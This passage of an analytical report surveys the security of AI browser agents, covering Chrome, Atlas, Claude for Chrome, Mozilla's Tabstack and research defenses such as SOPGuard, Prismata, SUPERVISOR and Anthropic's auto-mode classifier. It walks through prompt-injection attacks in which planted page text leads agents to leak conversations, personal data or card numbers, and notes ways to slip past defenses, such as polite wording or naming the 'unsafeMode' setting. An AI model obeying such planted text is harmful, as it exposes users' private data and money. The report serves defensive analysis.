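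5. If the site isn't sensitive, Chrome opens it when the agent has already used it during the task or when Google's server has told the agent to go there.
6. Any other site counts as new. Depending on its settings, Chrome asks Google's server, asks the user, or simply opens the page.

By default, Chromium's code prompts the user about sensitive sites but opens new sites without confirmation. It includes a trial mode in which Chrome queries the server about a new site and records the answer but does not act on it. Developers often use such a mode to find out how many legitimate visits a rule would block before they enforce it. Chromium also has an option to hide frames from other sites in the agent's screenshots, but it is part of a feature that is off by default.

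The code therefore included parts of the December design that it didn't enforce by default. Users may still have had these protections, because Google can change such settings in trials without releasing a new version of Chrome. Google's servers may also check the planner's proposals before they reach the browser. The public code doesn't show whether Google does either of these things.

Since then, Google has announced additions mostly for companies. Administrators can list the addresses where auto browse may or may not act, according to Google's *Gemini in Chrome*. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) reported that Chrome's History labels pages the agent opened in the background, and that company rules against exporting data apply to an employee's agent as well as the employee. It also repeated that Chrome limits the agent to relevant origins, but did not say whether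 this now includes the read-only set.

### Attacks by Trail of Bits

Trail of Bits attacked several browsers with built-in agents and published the results in January 2026. It didn't name the browsers because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher and a company agree on when to publish a flaw, so outsiders can't tell which products had the flaws or whether anyone fixed them.

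The company divides an agent's surroundings into four zones: the chat, the servers that run the model, the websites where the user has private data, and the rest of the internet. It found that data moved between these zones without adequate checks. Outside text could enter the chat and mislead the model. Private data from a website could enter the chat, and data from the chat could be used to change something on a website or be sent to an attacker's server.

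These failures are more serious in combination. Misleading text alone made one agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. When the agent could also open web pages, the text could make it send out details from the conversation. When it could also use the user's logins, it fetched private data from another site and sent that out too. The browsers automatically attached the user's cookies to the agent's requests, so the other site responded as if the user had made them.

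Another attack silently signed the user in to an account that the attacker controlled. The attacker could then see anything the user entered while believing the account was their own. Hiding the user's password does not prevent this attack, because it uses the attacker's account rather than the user's.

Some of the browsers restricted which sites the agent could contact, but Trail of Bits found that data could still leak through requests that appeared to involve well-known, permitted services. A list of trusted sites therefore gives less protection than it appears to if the agent can choose the exact address. Chrome's rule on addresses written by the model is meant to prevent such leaks.

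Trail of Bits proposed a stricter rule, based on the same-origin policy. The browser would record the origin of every page and file that enters the chat. With one origin in the chat, the agent could send requests only to that origin. With two or more, it couldn't send any, because nobody could tell which one had influenced the model. This would prevent most leaks between sites, but it would also stop the agent copying ingredients from a recipe site to a supermarket's site, which is the sort of task Google built auto browse to do.

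### University of Washington tests of seven products

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, named the products they tested. In late January and early February 2026, they built simple websites and asked each agent questions that would reveal what it could read and do. They tested Atlas with and without its agent mode.

| Product | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Reads hidden password text | Types into a page when asked |
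|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | yes | no | yes, if logged in | yes |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | with permission | yes | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | with permission | no | yes, in auto browse |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | no | no | yes, except passwords |
| Atlas, without agent mode | no | through chat memory | no | after switching to agent mode |
| Edge with Copilot | no | yes | no | no |
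| Brave Leo | no | with permission | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no | no |

The first four could both read frames from other origins and type into pages, so a planted instruction that worked could move data from one origin to another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did this with Atlas in agent mode. In one test the outer page obtained content from a frame embedded in it, and in another the frame obtained content from the page around it, as if an advert had read the email next to it. They found no working injection for the other three, but they didn't try to develop sophisticated ones.

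Chrome's result matches Google's account of its first version, which didn't restrict what the model could read. Under the full design, Chrome would have hidden the frame unless the gate judged it relevant to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also pointed out that Google hadn't explained how the gate judges relevance or how well it withstands an attack.

As an extension with access to every site, Claude for Chrome could run its own JavaScript inside a page, including in frames from other origins. None of the other agents showed this ability. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used it to demonstrate how one site could forge the user's actions on another, though without a working prompt injection. Claude for Chrome and Atlas's agent could also read passwords that appeared on the screen as dots, so hiding a password from the screenshot is not enough to protect it from these agents.

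The safer products were also less useful. Firefox sent the model a page's text only when the user clicked a button to summarize it, and it left out embedded frames. This limited how much the agent could leak, but it also prevented the agent from doing tasks such as booking a train.

Some of the "no" entries in the table may mean that the model refused to act, rather than that the browser has a built-in limit like Firefox's. Comet, Claude and Gemini declined to follow instructions on a page even when the researchers asked them to, and Claude or Gemini might behave differently if an attacker worded the instructions better. Atlas without agent mode sometimes included frames in early experiments but later didn't, which suggests its limit came from the model's training or instructions.

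Some agents also mixed information from different sites in their saved chat history. Comet, for example, could list facts it had read on several unrelated test pages. A false phone number from a fake bank site could therefore reappear weeks later as an answer to a question about the real bank, even if the fake site contained no planted instruction. Limiting which sites the agent may open wouldn't remove what it had already stored.

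The researchers gave every company more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete attack from the injection onwards. The evidence does have that gap, but the researchers still found that Atlas could carry data between origins. Perplexity also declined, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond, according to a later news release from the University of Washington. Gifts from Microsoft, whose Edge browser was among the more restricted products, partly funded the research.

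In the paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended avoiding these browsers for now. Their summary for the public is milder and advises caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome.

### How often data crosses between sites

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues used imitation websites to measure how often an attack would work. The Washington tests had shown only what agents could do. An agent first handled private data on one site, such as a bank or pharmacy, and then did a harmless task on another, where an attacker had planted an instruction to disclose the data. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

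Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, or 66%. On imitation Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole page, it leaked the data in 29 of 30 runs. On the other sites, where the attacker could only post content, the rate was 58%. These were deliberate attacks on test pages, with only three runs for each pairing of sites, but an agent that fails this often can't replace the same-origin policy.

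Better attacks also raised the leak rate sharply, so a low rate against simple attacks is weak evidence of safety. The open-source browser BrowserOS, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, leaked data from an imitation staff portal to an imitation Reddit page in 3% of runs when people wrote the planted text. The rate rose to 49% when GPT-5.4 itself refined the text over several rounds.

Data also crossed between origins without an attacker. When the user asked BrowserOS to summarize a page and write the summary into a text box on it, the summary always included private data from an embedded frame. Few people know which parts of a page come from another site, though the user had arguably asked for this. No data leaked when the agent visited two separate pages with no planted text.

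Wang and colleagues then built SOPGuard, an addition to BrowserOS that labels data with its origin. The label stays with the data when the model summarizes or rewrites it. If the agent is about to write the data to a different origin, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. SOPGuard eliminated the leaks in their tests, made the browser 2% to 6% slower and had no significant effect on how many tasks the agent completed.

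That result covers only leaks that the user did not approve. SOPGuard would also ask the user to approve many harmless transfers. If someone wanted the agent to add the train booking to a calendar, SOPGuard would interrupt because the ticket site and the calendar have different origins. The Trail of Bits rule would forbid the transfer, while Chrome's design could allow it without asking if both sites were in the read-writable set. SOPGuard gives the user more control than Chrome's design, but users who are often asked about harmless transfers may start approving requests without reading them.

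None of these rules deals well with a leak inside a single site. *SPIDES* (2026) describes a social network on which a malicious private message tells the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. Both pages have the same origin, so a check on origins does not detect the leak. Trail of Bits had demonstrated a similar problem on Instagram, where a direct message led an agent to disclose contact names and parts of other messages, and the agent could send this data out through Instagram's own chat. To catch such a leak, the software has to check which data the agent is using and which field it is filling in, as well as which site it is on.

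## May to July 2026: rules for filling and submitting forms

Most leaks inside a single site go through a form, such as a profile page or a message box. Submitting a form can send private data to whoever runs the page, spend money, or make a statement in the user's name, such as a complaint or a job application. The user may be able to cancel an order but can't take back a phone number once a stranger has it.

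Agents can also misuse forms when no attacker is involved. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) found 30 vulnerabilities in eight agents, including automatically filling in sensitive personal information. In mid-2026, Mozilla responded to an attack on its own agent by setting fixed rules for forms, and researchers at UC Berkeley published a system that decides which parts of a page an agent may use.

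### The attack on Tabstack

Tabstack is a Mozilla service that lets developers run a browsing agent on remote computers. The developer sends a task in plain English, and Mozilla's open-source engine, Pilo, carries it out. According to Tabstack's *Scaling Web Automation with Pilo and Agentic AI*, Pilo reads each page through the accessibility tree and uses that to decide the next step.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, describe asking Tabstack to summarize a page they controlled. Invisible text on the page contained other instructions for the agent. Instead of writing the summary, the agent went to a form on another site, typed in the user's message and the rest of the conversation, and submitted the form to the researchers' server.

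The agent's reasoning log shows that it mistook the planted steps for part of the task. It noticed no conflict with the user's request and didn't ask for confirmation. Developers could have added guardrails, which describe in plain language what the agent must not do. Tabstack's *How to Use the Automate Endpoint* calls these critical for preventing unintended actions, but they are optional and are only more text for the model to weigh against the page's instructions.

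Brave reported the flaw on 13 May 2026, and Mozilla confirmed it the next day. On 1 June, Mozilla deployed a fix and Brave verified it.

Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* explains the fix. One part of it puts tags and a warning around all text from the web. Mozilla calls this separation structural because ordinary code adds the tags every time. But the model can still ignore them, so they don't create the boundary between instructions and data that David C says language models lack. The larger change was a set of rules that apply even if the attacker misleads the model.

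### Mozilla's form rule

Mozilla calls the new software an action firewall. It checks each action the model proposes for a form before the browser carries it out, and doesn't search the page for suspicious wording. The check is based on the type of field, where the value came from, whether a person approved it, and which hosts are involved. A host is the part of a web address that names the computer, such as www.example.com.

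Mozilla describes the conditions without giving the order in which the code checks them. They amount to roughly this procedure:

1. If the developer has turned the rule off, with a setting named "unsafeMode", the action goes ahead.
2. If the developer has listed the page's host as trusted, along with every host to which the form could send its data, the action also goes ahead. A submit button can override a form's usual destination, so the list has to include those destinations too.
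3. If the developer gave the site's address as the starting point of the task, Mozilla treats this as consent to interact with that site. An address that the agent chose doesn't count, because a hijacked agent could have chosen it.
4. On any other page, the agent may fill in search boxes, date pickers, sliders and combo boxes (lists that the user can also type into). The firewall stops it from filling in free-text or sensitive fields by itself.
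5. If the form contains data that the agent entered and that needed approval but never got it, the firewall blocks the submission.
6. If the agent has used only the permitted controls, it may submit the form, but only to the same host as the page. If the firewall can't establish the page's host, it blocks the submission.

Blocking when information is missing is known as failing closed. It costs some legitimate submissions, but an attacker gains nothing by confusing the check.

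The rule applies unless the developer relaxes it, which they can do for a single request. By contrast, agent-browser's *Security*, the documentation of a command-line browser for AI agents, says that its limits on navigation and actions are off until someone turns them on. The attack on Tabstack worked with the default settings, with the optional guardrails off.

When the firewall blocks an action and nobody is available to answer questions, Pilo prints a message explaining how to proceed. Only the user sees this message. If the model also received it, an attacker could plant text instructing the agent to persuade the user to turn the firewall off. The protection is modest because Pilo's code is public, so an attacker can look up the name of the setting and include it in the planted text.

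### A date picker, a contact form and a passenger form

In the train booking example, suppose the developer gives no starting address and the agent finds the ticket site by searching. It chooses Leeds and Edinburgh from two combo boxes, sets the date picker to Friday and presses the search button. These controls are all permitted, so the search should go through without approval if the results come from the same host. A site that sends searches from its "www" address to a separate booking address would fail this test, even if one company runs both.

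In an example from Tabstack's guide, the developer supplies a name, email address, company name and message for a contact form, and gives the contact page as the starting address. Mozilla would treat that address as consent. But the agent might reach the same form by following a link while checking which of several hotels accept dogs. The firewall should then stop it before it types the message, even if the user would have been happy for it to ask about dogs.

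The passenger form asks for a name, a date of birth and a phone number. If the agent found the ticket site itself, the firewall should block the name and phone number until someone approves them. The date of birth is a harder case because it is personal but many sites collect it with a date picker. Mozilla doesn't say whether the sensitivity of the data or the type of control takes priority.

The attacker's form is presented as a passenger check and has fields for a name, a date of birth and a card number. The firewall should block this form too, even if a classifier missed the planted sentence and the sentence misled the model. But the same rule applies to the real form, so somebody has to approve it before the booking can continue.

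The developer can avoid this by adding the ticket site to the trusted list. The agent can then submit the real passenger form without approval, while the attacker's page stays blocked. Payment may require another entry on the list, since the card form often belongs to a different company. Each entry also covers the whole host, including pages where strangers can post. If an attacker planted a review with instructions to post the passenger's phone number as a reply, the firewall would no longer stop the agent from doing so.

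Mozilla has not published how many legitimate forms its rule blocks or how often attacks succeed against it. The evidence that the rule works is its design and Brave's check that the original attack had stopped working.

### The same-host condition on a hostile page

According to Mozilla, an attacker's page can label a field as a search box but can't make the agent submit the data to a domain the attacker controls. This is true if the attacker has only planted a form on somebody else's site, because the firewall detects that the form submits to a different host from the page's. If the attacker owns the page, a form that submits to the same host sends the data to the attacker.

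The remaining protection is the check on the type of field, which relies on the page's own description of its fields. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) warns that any safety check that trusts a control's label "inherits the attacker's framing". Mozilla's firewall also checks where a value came from, which might stop the agent from typing a conversation into a fake search box. But Mozilla doesn't explain which sources it accepts for the permitted controls.

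The starting address creates another weakness. In Brave's test, the agent was asked to summarize the attacker's page and reached the form on a second domain by itself. The new rule blocks that. If the form had been on the first page, the developer's starting address might have counted as consent to fill it in. Someone who asks for a summary of a page hasn't agreed to give its owner anything, so reading a site and filling in its forms should probably have separate consent settings.

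Code on a hostile page can also read a field as the agent types, before the agent presses "submit". The University of Washington's example is a planted instruction to enter a summary into a form that submits itself. Checking where a form sends its data is therefore useful on an honest site, but it can't protect data the agent has already typed into a hostile page.

On an honest site, the rule catches some leaks that a limit on origins would miss. In the *SPIDES* attack, for example, the agent copies a recovery email address into the user's public profile on a social network, so the data never leaves the site. If the profile field accepts free text, the agent would need approval to fill it in. The developer would lose this protection by listing the social network as trusted or starting the task there.

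### What the person approves

Approval is only useful if the person knows what they are approving. Tabstack's *How to Use Interactive Mode* describes how a developer can let the agent ask for form data:

1. The agent reaches a form that needs personal data and pauses.
2. Tabstack sends the developer's application a list of the fields, the page's title and address, and a description of the form.
3. The application gets the values, for example by asking the user, and sends them back.
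4. Tabstack fills in the fields without showing the values to the model, and the agent resumes.
5. If the site rejects a value, such as a badly formatted email address, the application receives the error and can send a correction.

This keeps personal details out of the model's context, much as a password manager does for passwords. It is off by default. When it is off, the agent doesn't ask for the data and tries to continue without it. When it is on, the application has two minutes to answer a request. After that the task has to start again from the beginning, so the feature doesn't suit users who are away while the agent works.

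Tabstack suggests that a second AI agent could supply the data from its own context, with no human involved. This would remove the delay, but what Mozilla calls human approval could then be another model's decision, based on a description that a hostile page may have influenced.

The request includes the page's address but not the form's destination. In Tabstack's sample program, the user sees only the field labels, such as "Your email address", and any options. If a developer copied the program unchanged, users could enter a card number without seeing which site requested it.

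Irshad and colleagues propose a stricter kind of approval. Their browser reads the destination, recipient, amount and any attached file from the form it is about to submit, and works out whether these details came from the user's request or from the page. It displays them outside the page, where the site can't change or cover them, and blocks the action unless the user approves. Just before the action runs, the browser checks that it still matches what the user approved.

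This could help with forms that pass the same-host test. For instance, a contact form might send its data to the company's own server but include a hidden field that makes the server forward the message to an outsider. The destination looks correct, so the user also needs to see the recipient.

Irshad and colleagues tested their design on 24 scenarios with five open-weight models. Without the design, 68% to 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With it, no attacks succeeded and the agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. A program stood in for the user, so the tests didn't measure whether a busy person would read the details before approving.

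### Prismata's permissions for parts of a page

Mozilla's rule uses the same list of permitted controls for every task. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) derives the permissions from the task instead. An agent ordering a bow tie should be able to press the purchase button but not reset the password or send messages, even though the same site offers all three.

A model has to read the page to work out what each button does, and the page may contain an attack on that model. Prismata limits this danger by showing the model as little of the page as possible. A web page is a tree, in which a section contains a list, the list contains a product, and the product contains a button. Prismata works through the tree as follows:

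1. For each link, button or field, a model sees the user's task and the chain of containers from the top of the page down to that element. It decides whether the task requires the element. A planted review elsewhere on the page isn't in the chain, so it can't influence the decision.
2. A second check works out who wrote each part: the site's developer, a user, a seller or an outside party such as an advertiser. It labels each container before looking inside. A heading such as "Reviews" marks everything below it as users' content, and nothing in there can regain a higher level of trust.
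3. Another model sees only the task and decides which kinds of content the agent needs. Prismata removes the rest. Reviews that the agent needs become read-only, so it can't click or type in them.
4. Ordinary code applies the stricter result of the checks and rejects any action that exceeds it.

In the train booking example, Prismata would probably delete the travellers' reviews, since finding a Friday ticket under £60 doesn't require them. If the user had asked for a train with good reviews, the agent could read the planted sentence but couldn't click the link below it.

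The weak spot is an element whose own chain contains an attacker's text, with no heading or other clue above it. Villa and colleagues looked for such cases on 5,664 pages, using language models to label the content. Of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, 1,086 contained something the agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no clue above them. That is 0.1% of all the untrusted content, the figure Villa and colleagues report, but 8.7% of the content with a usable control, which is where an attacker would look to place text. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, which shouldn't change anything on a well-built site, and 15 were buttons, input fields or similar controls.

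Villa and colleagues tested Prismata on imitation websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, with an agent that used GPT-5.4-mini. They added pop-ups containing a false shortcut, a claim that the task was finished, or a command to ignore earlier instructions. They counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content.

| Test | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | Tasks completed without Prismata | Tasks completed with Prismata |
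|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| False shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False completion | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |

Attack success fell from 85.5% to 0.7% on average, and to zero in a smaller test on 20 tasks with attacks adapted to the defense. The agent completed far more of its tasks under attack because the pop-ups no longer distracted it.

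Without an attack, Prismata reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.3 percentage points, or about one in nine of the tasks that the agent would otherwise have finished. This agent failed most of its tasks even without Prismata, so the reduction could be different for a more capable one. In a comparison on 20 tasks, Prismata raised the estimated cost of the models from $1.11 to $1.62, even with savings from reusing earlier decisions. The total time spent on model requests rose about two and a half times, although some requests can run at the same time.

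These tests provide little evidence about forms, because clicking a pop-up is a different failure from giving away data. In the closest test, an attack tried to change the email address on the user's account. It succeeded in one of 21 attempts without Prismata and none with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Prismata also checks which field the agent uses but not what it types there. If the user asks the agent to contact a company, the message box is part of the task, and a misled agent could type the wrong information into it. Mozilla's rule does depend on where the value came from. Like the same-host condition, Prismata's main guarantee assumes an honest site, because an attacker who writes the whole page also writes the headings and containers that Prismata relies on.

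### Fixed rules and learned detection

A learned detector classifies a form or action as suspicious or normal. It can let a normal passenger form through without approval, but an attacker can try to make a fake form look normal.

*When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied pages that use persuasion instead of direct commands to the AI. In one example, a customer survey offers a prize draw and asks for a bank card number. In another, a pop-up on a survey claims to verify the user's identity, and the agent fills in and submits the personal details. Across five open-source agent frameworks, all using the older model GPT-4o, such attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average. Forging a trusted identity worked more than 80% of the time.

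Before an action runs, their defense, SUPERVISOR, checks whether the page conflicts with what the agent already knows, such as the correct address of the user's bank, and whether the action fits the user's goal. Giving a phone number to sign up for a course fits. Giving a bank card number to register for a website's membership appears to fit but goes further than the user intended, and giving a social security number while searching for medicine plainly conflicts. A list of field types isn't enough to make these distinctions, because the same field may be appropriate in one task and dangerous in another.

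Wu and colleagues report that SUPERVISOR reduced attack success by up to 78.1% on average and added 7.7% to the running time. If the overall average attack success rate fell by that much, about 15% of attacks would still succeed.

*WebSentinel* (2026) uses a language model to judge parts of a page, including forms. It instructs the model to check whether a form uses misleading language to request sensitive data, and whether the fields suit the page, as card details suit a checkout page. It also tells the model that a part of the page without misleading or coercive wording is typically harmless. This should reduce false alarms, but it gives attackers a reason to write politely, since a calm request to confirm a passenger's details might pass where an urgent warning about a frozen account would not.

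The methods therefore make different mistakes.

| Safeguard | Basis for the decision | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's form rule | Field type, source of the value, approval and hosts | Blocks a legitimate form, or accepts a hostile page's description of its fields |
| Prismata | Who wrote each part of the page and what the task needs | Removes a control the task needs, or allows the wrong data in a permitted field |
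| SUPERVISOR | Whether the page and the action fit the user's goal | Accepts a plausible but false reason for a request |
| *WebSentinel* | Wording of the form and whether its fields suit the page | Accepts a politely worded fake |

None of the published tests compares these safeguards on the same forms, so their attack success rates can't be used to rank them. For a card number or a private message, where one mistake can do serious harm, the fixed rule is the safer starting point because an attacker can't get past it with better wording. Its drawback is the number of approvals the user has to give. A developer could reduce that number by running a learned check first and asking the user only about suspicious forms, as Anthropic does in Claude's Chrome extension, where the action classifier can block an action or pause it for approval. But any form that the classifier wrongly labeled safe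 would then be sent without a person seeing it.

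## July and August 2026: classifiers that approve actions for the user

In August 2026, Anthropic released Claude in Chrome to all paying users and stopped requiring their approval for every action. For nearly all actions, a learned classifier now compares each step with the user's request by default, and Claude carries out the steps that pass. Anthropic took this mechanism from auto mode in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, so much of the evidence about it comes from programming. Users can return to manual approval in the settings.

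### Training, warnings and blocks

Anthropic trains Claude against a library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack works on a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and classifiers. Protection against a new kind of attack therefore tends to come after someone has found it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the model's safety report, describes its page classifiers, or probes, as small detectors trained on the model's internal representations (the numbers it computes while processing text). When a probe raises an alarm, it still only warns Claude, which may then check with the user before acting.

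The action classifier can block a step, such as opening a new website or typing into a page, even if an attacker has completely fooled Claude. In the train booking example, Claude could now search for trains and select the £52 one without asking the user.

According to Anthropic's safety guide, Claude still asks the user before certain high-risk actions, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information, and before opening a financial site. During the 2025 pilot, Anthropic blocked financial sites altogether. In the guide, Anthropic still advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, legal documents or medical information. It also holds users responsible for everything Claude buys, sends or publishes, including steps they never saw.

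### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that people approve almost every request. Claude Code used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. But when Claude presented a plan for a whole piece of work, users rejected it 39% of the time. People seem to think harder about a single large decision than about each of many small ones.

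A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude to stop asking before running shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, telling them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six commands that auto mode allowed.

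The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Booking a train and filling in the passenger form could easily take 50 clicks and keystrokes, so if an agent asked about each one, its user would stop paying close attention before the agent reached the payment page.

These results cast doubt on OpenAI's estimate that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. If an agent asked for confirmation before 46 of its 50 serious errors and users caught 13.6% of those, they would stop only about six. Browser users would probably catch more. The testers were working on somebody else's project in a test environment and had little to lose, and most people find a shell command harder to judge than a payment to the wrong shop. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. Still,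 users would have to catch far more errors than the testers did for confirmations to give the protection OpenAI claimed.

Data from real sessions also favors auto mode. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and people working on riskier systems may prefer manual approval, which could explain part of the difference.

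Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow.

### How auto mode's action classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens when the agent proposes an action:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits to files inside the user's project.
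2. For any other action, the harness sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the commands it has issued. It removes Claude's own explanations and everything the tools returned.
3. The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons through it before making the final decision.
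5. A blocked action goes back to Claude with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

The classifier's input excludes the tools' output, which could contain planted text, and Claude's explanations, which could wrongly present the action as safe if Claude is hijacked or overconfident. Google similarly keeps planted text away from Chrome's critic.

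The drawback is that the classifier can't tell where a value came from. If the user asks Claude to cancel a train booking, the classifier may be unable to tell whether Claude read the booking number on the user's account page or guessed it.

Under the consent rules, anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction. More than 20 default rules cover actions such as mass deletion, sending private data outside and switching off logs. Anthropic later added a category of actions that the classifier is never supposed to approve, including sending secrets to an outside service.

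The browser version separates the action classifier from page content less strictly. Anthropic's safety guide says that the automated check can see the latest screenshot and that Anthropic can keep a copy. The check presumably needs the image because the position of a click doesn't show what the click would do. But the screenshot includes any text an attacker has placed in plain view, such as a convincing notice, so planted text can reach the classifier, which auto mode's design for Claude Code was meant to prevent. White text on a white background wouldn't be visible in the screenshot.

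### Error rates in programming tasks

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions by its own staff, on real cases where Claude went further than the user allowed, and on artificial attempts to steal data.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

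The second stage removes almost all the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Claude usually needs only one retry after a false alarm, because it looks for another route instead of stopping. But blocking one harmless action in 12 would still make long tasks frustrating, and users might turn the check off.

The 17% miss rate is the most worrying figure and the least certain, because it comes from only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. A browser agent could make the same mistake if it treated "sort out Friday's train" as permission to cancel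 a ticket the user still wanted.

Anthropic concluded that auto mode is clearly better for people who had been skipping permission checks and arguably worse for people who review every action carefully. The study of testers suggests that few people are that careful, at least late in a session.

Results also depend on which actions the testers choose. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the system it was protecting, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these were file edits, which the fixed rules allow without consulting the classifier. The classifier seems good at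 stopping plainly dangerous commands but much less reliable when the user's permission is unclear.

### The August browser tests

By August, Anthropic's older browser test had become too easy for its models and no longer distinguished between them, so the company switched to attacks that professional red-teamers had written. The new results count only attacks that reached the model, because an agent can't obey planted text on a page it never opens.

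Without other safeguards, these attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With the best page classifiers available in November 2025, the rate for Opus 4.5 was still 16.7%. With current page classifiers and the action classifier, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged that they would have done little harm.

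The system cards give more detail. The test for Opus 4.8 used 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the models' training, with ten attempts in each. A program in each environment checked whether the attack had worked. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports these results, with the models reasoning before they acted:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | Environments with at least one success | Attempts that succeeded in auto mode |
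|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

Newer and more capable models were not always harder to hijack. Mythos 5 was about as vulnerable as Opus 4.8, while an earlier version, Mythos Preview, had a hijacking rate of 5.9% in the Opus 4.8 system card. The classifiers almost removed these differences, which is a strong reason to judge the whole product instead of the model alone. Claude's products never run without these protections, so the first column shows the model's own resistance, not the risk to users.

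The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, overstates the evidence, though the article notes that the zero result applies only with auto mode on.

### Why the November safeguards failed against the new attacks

In the November 2025 test, the improved safeguards reduced the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, stopping about 83% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. On the new set, they reduced the rate from 17.6% to 16.7%, stopping only about 5%.

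The most likely explanation is that the November attacker used tricks the defenders already knew, and that a page classifier trained on similar attacks would recognize many of them. For the new set, professionals looked for fresh attacks in more complex web environments and adapted them until they worked against Opus 4.7. Perplexity's BrowseSafe also lost accuracy on unfamiliar attacks, but much less.

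A page classifier only warns Claude, so the outcome also depends on how Claude responds. According to the Opus 4.8 system card, the safeguards in use at the time reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, but on Sonnet 4.6 only from 50.7% to 23.6%. The probes may have been worse at detecting attacks on Sonnet 4.6, or that model may have heeded the warnings less often. Either could have contributed to the poor result for Opus 4.5, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

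So the 1.4% was a fair measurement of protection against one kind of attacker, but weak evidence of protection against a better one. The same could be true of the zeros from August.

### What zero successes can establish

Attacks may sometimes succeed even if none did in a test. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* still reasonably compatible with no successes is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

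Opus 5 faced 1,290 attempts, so the upper limit is 3/1,290, or about 0.23%. If an attacker planted a comment on a popular page and 10,000 agents read it, that rate would mean about 23 hijacked agents.

But the attempts weren't independent, since ten took place in each environment. When Opus 5 ran without safeguards, about 48 attempts succeeded, all in 11 environments. If successes had been spread at random, about 40 environments would have had at least one. So when the first attempt in an environment fails, the other nine will usually fail too, and repeating the attempt adds little information.

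If we cautiously count each environment only once, *n* is 129 and the upper limit rises to about 2.3%. The true limit is between 0.23% and 2.3%, depending on how strongly the attempts in each environment are related.

Anthropic's safety guide gives the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 as "less than 0.08%". One success in 1,290 attempts is 0.078%, so the figure appears to come from a single successful attack. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.37%, even if the attempts were independent.

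These limits also apply only to attacks like those in the test. The red-teamers developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on other models. An attacker who worked directly against Opus 5 and its classifiers might do better.

### Comparisons with other companies' models

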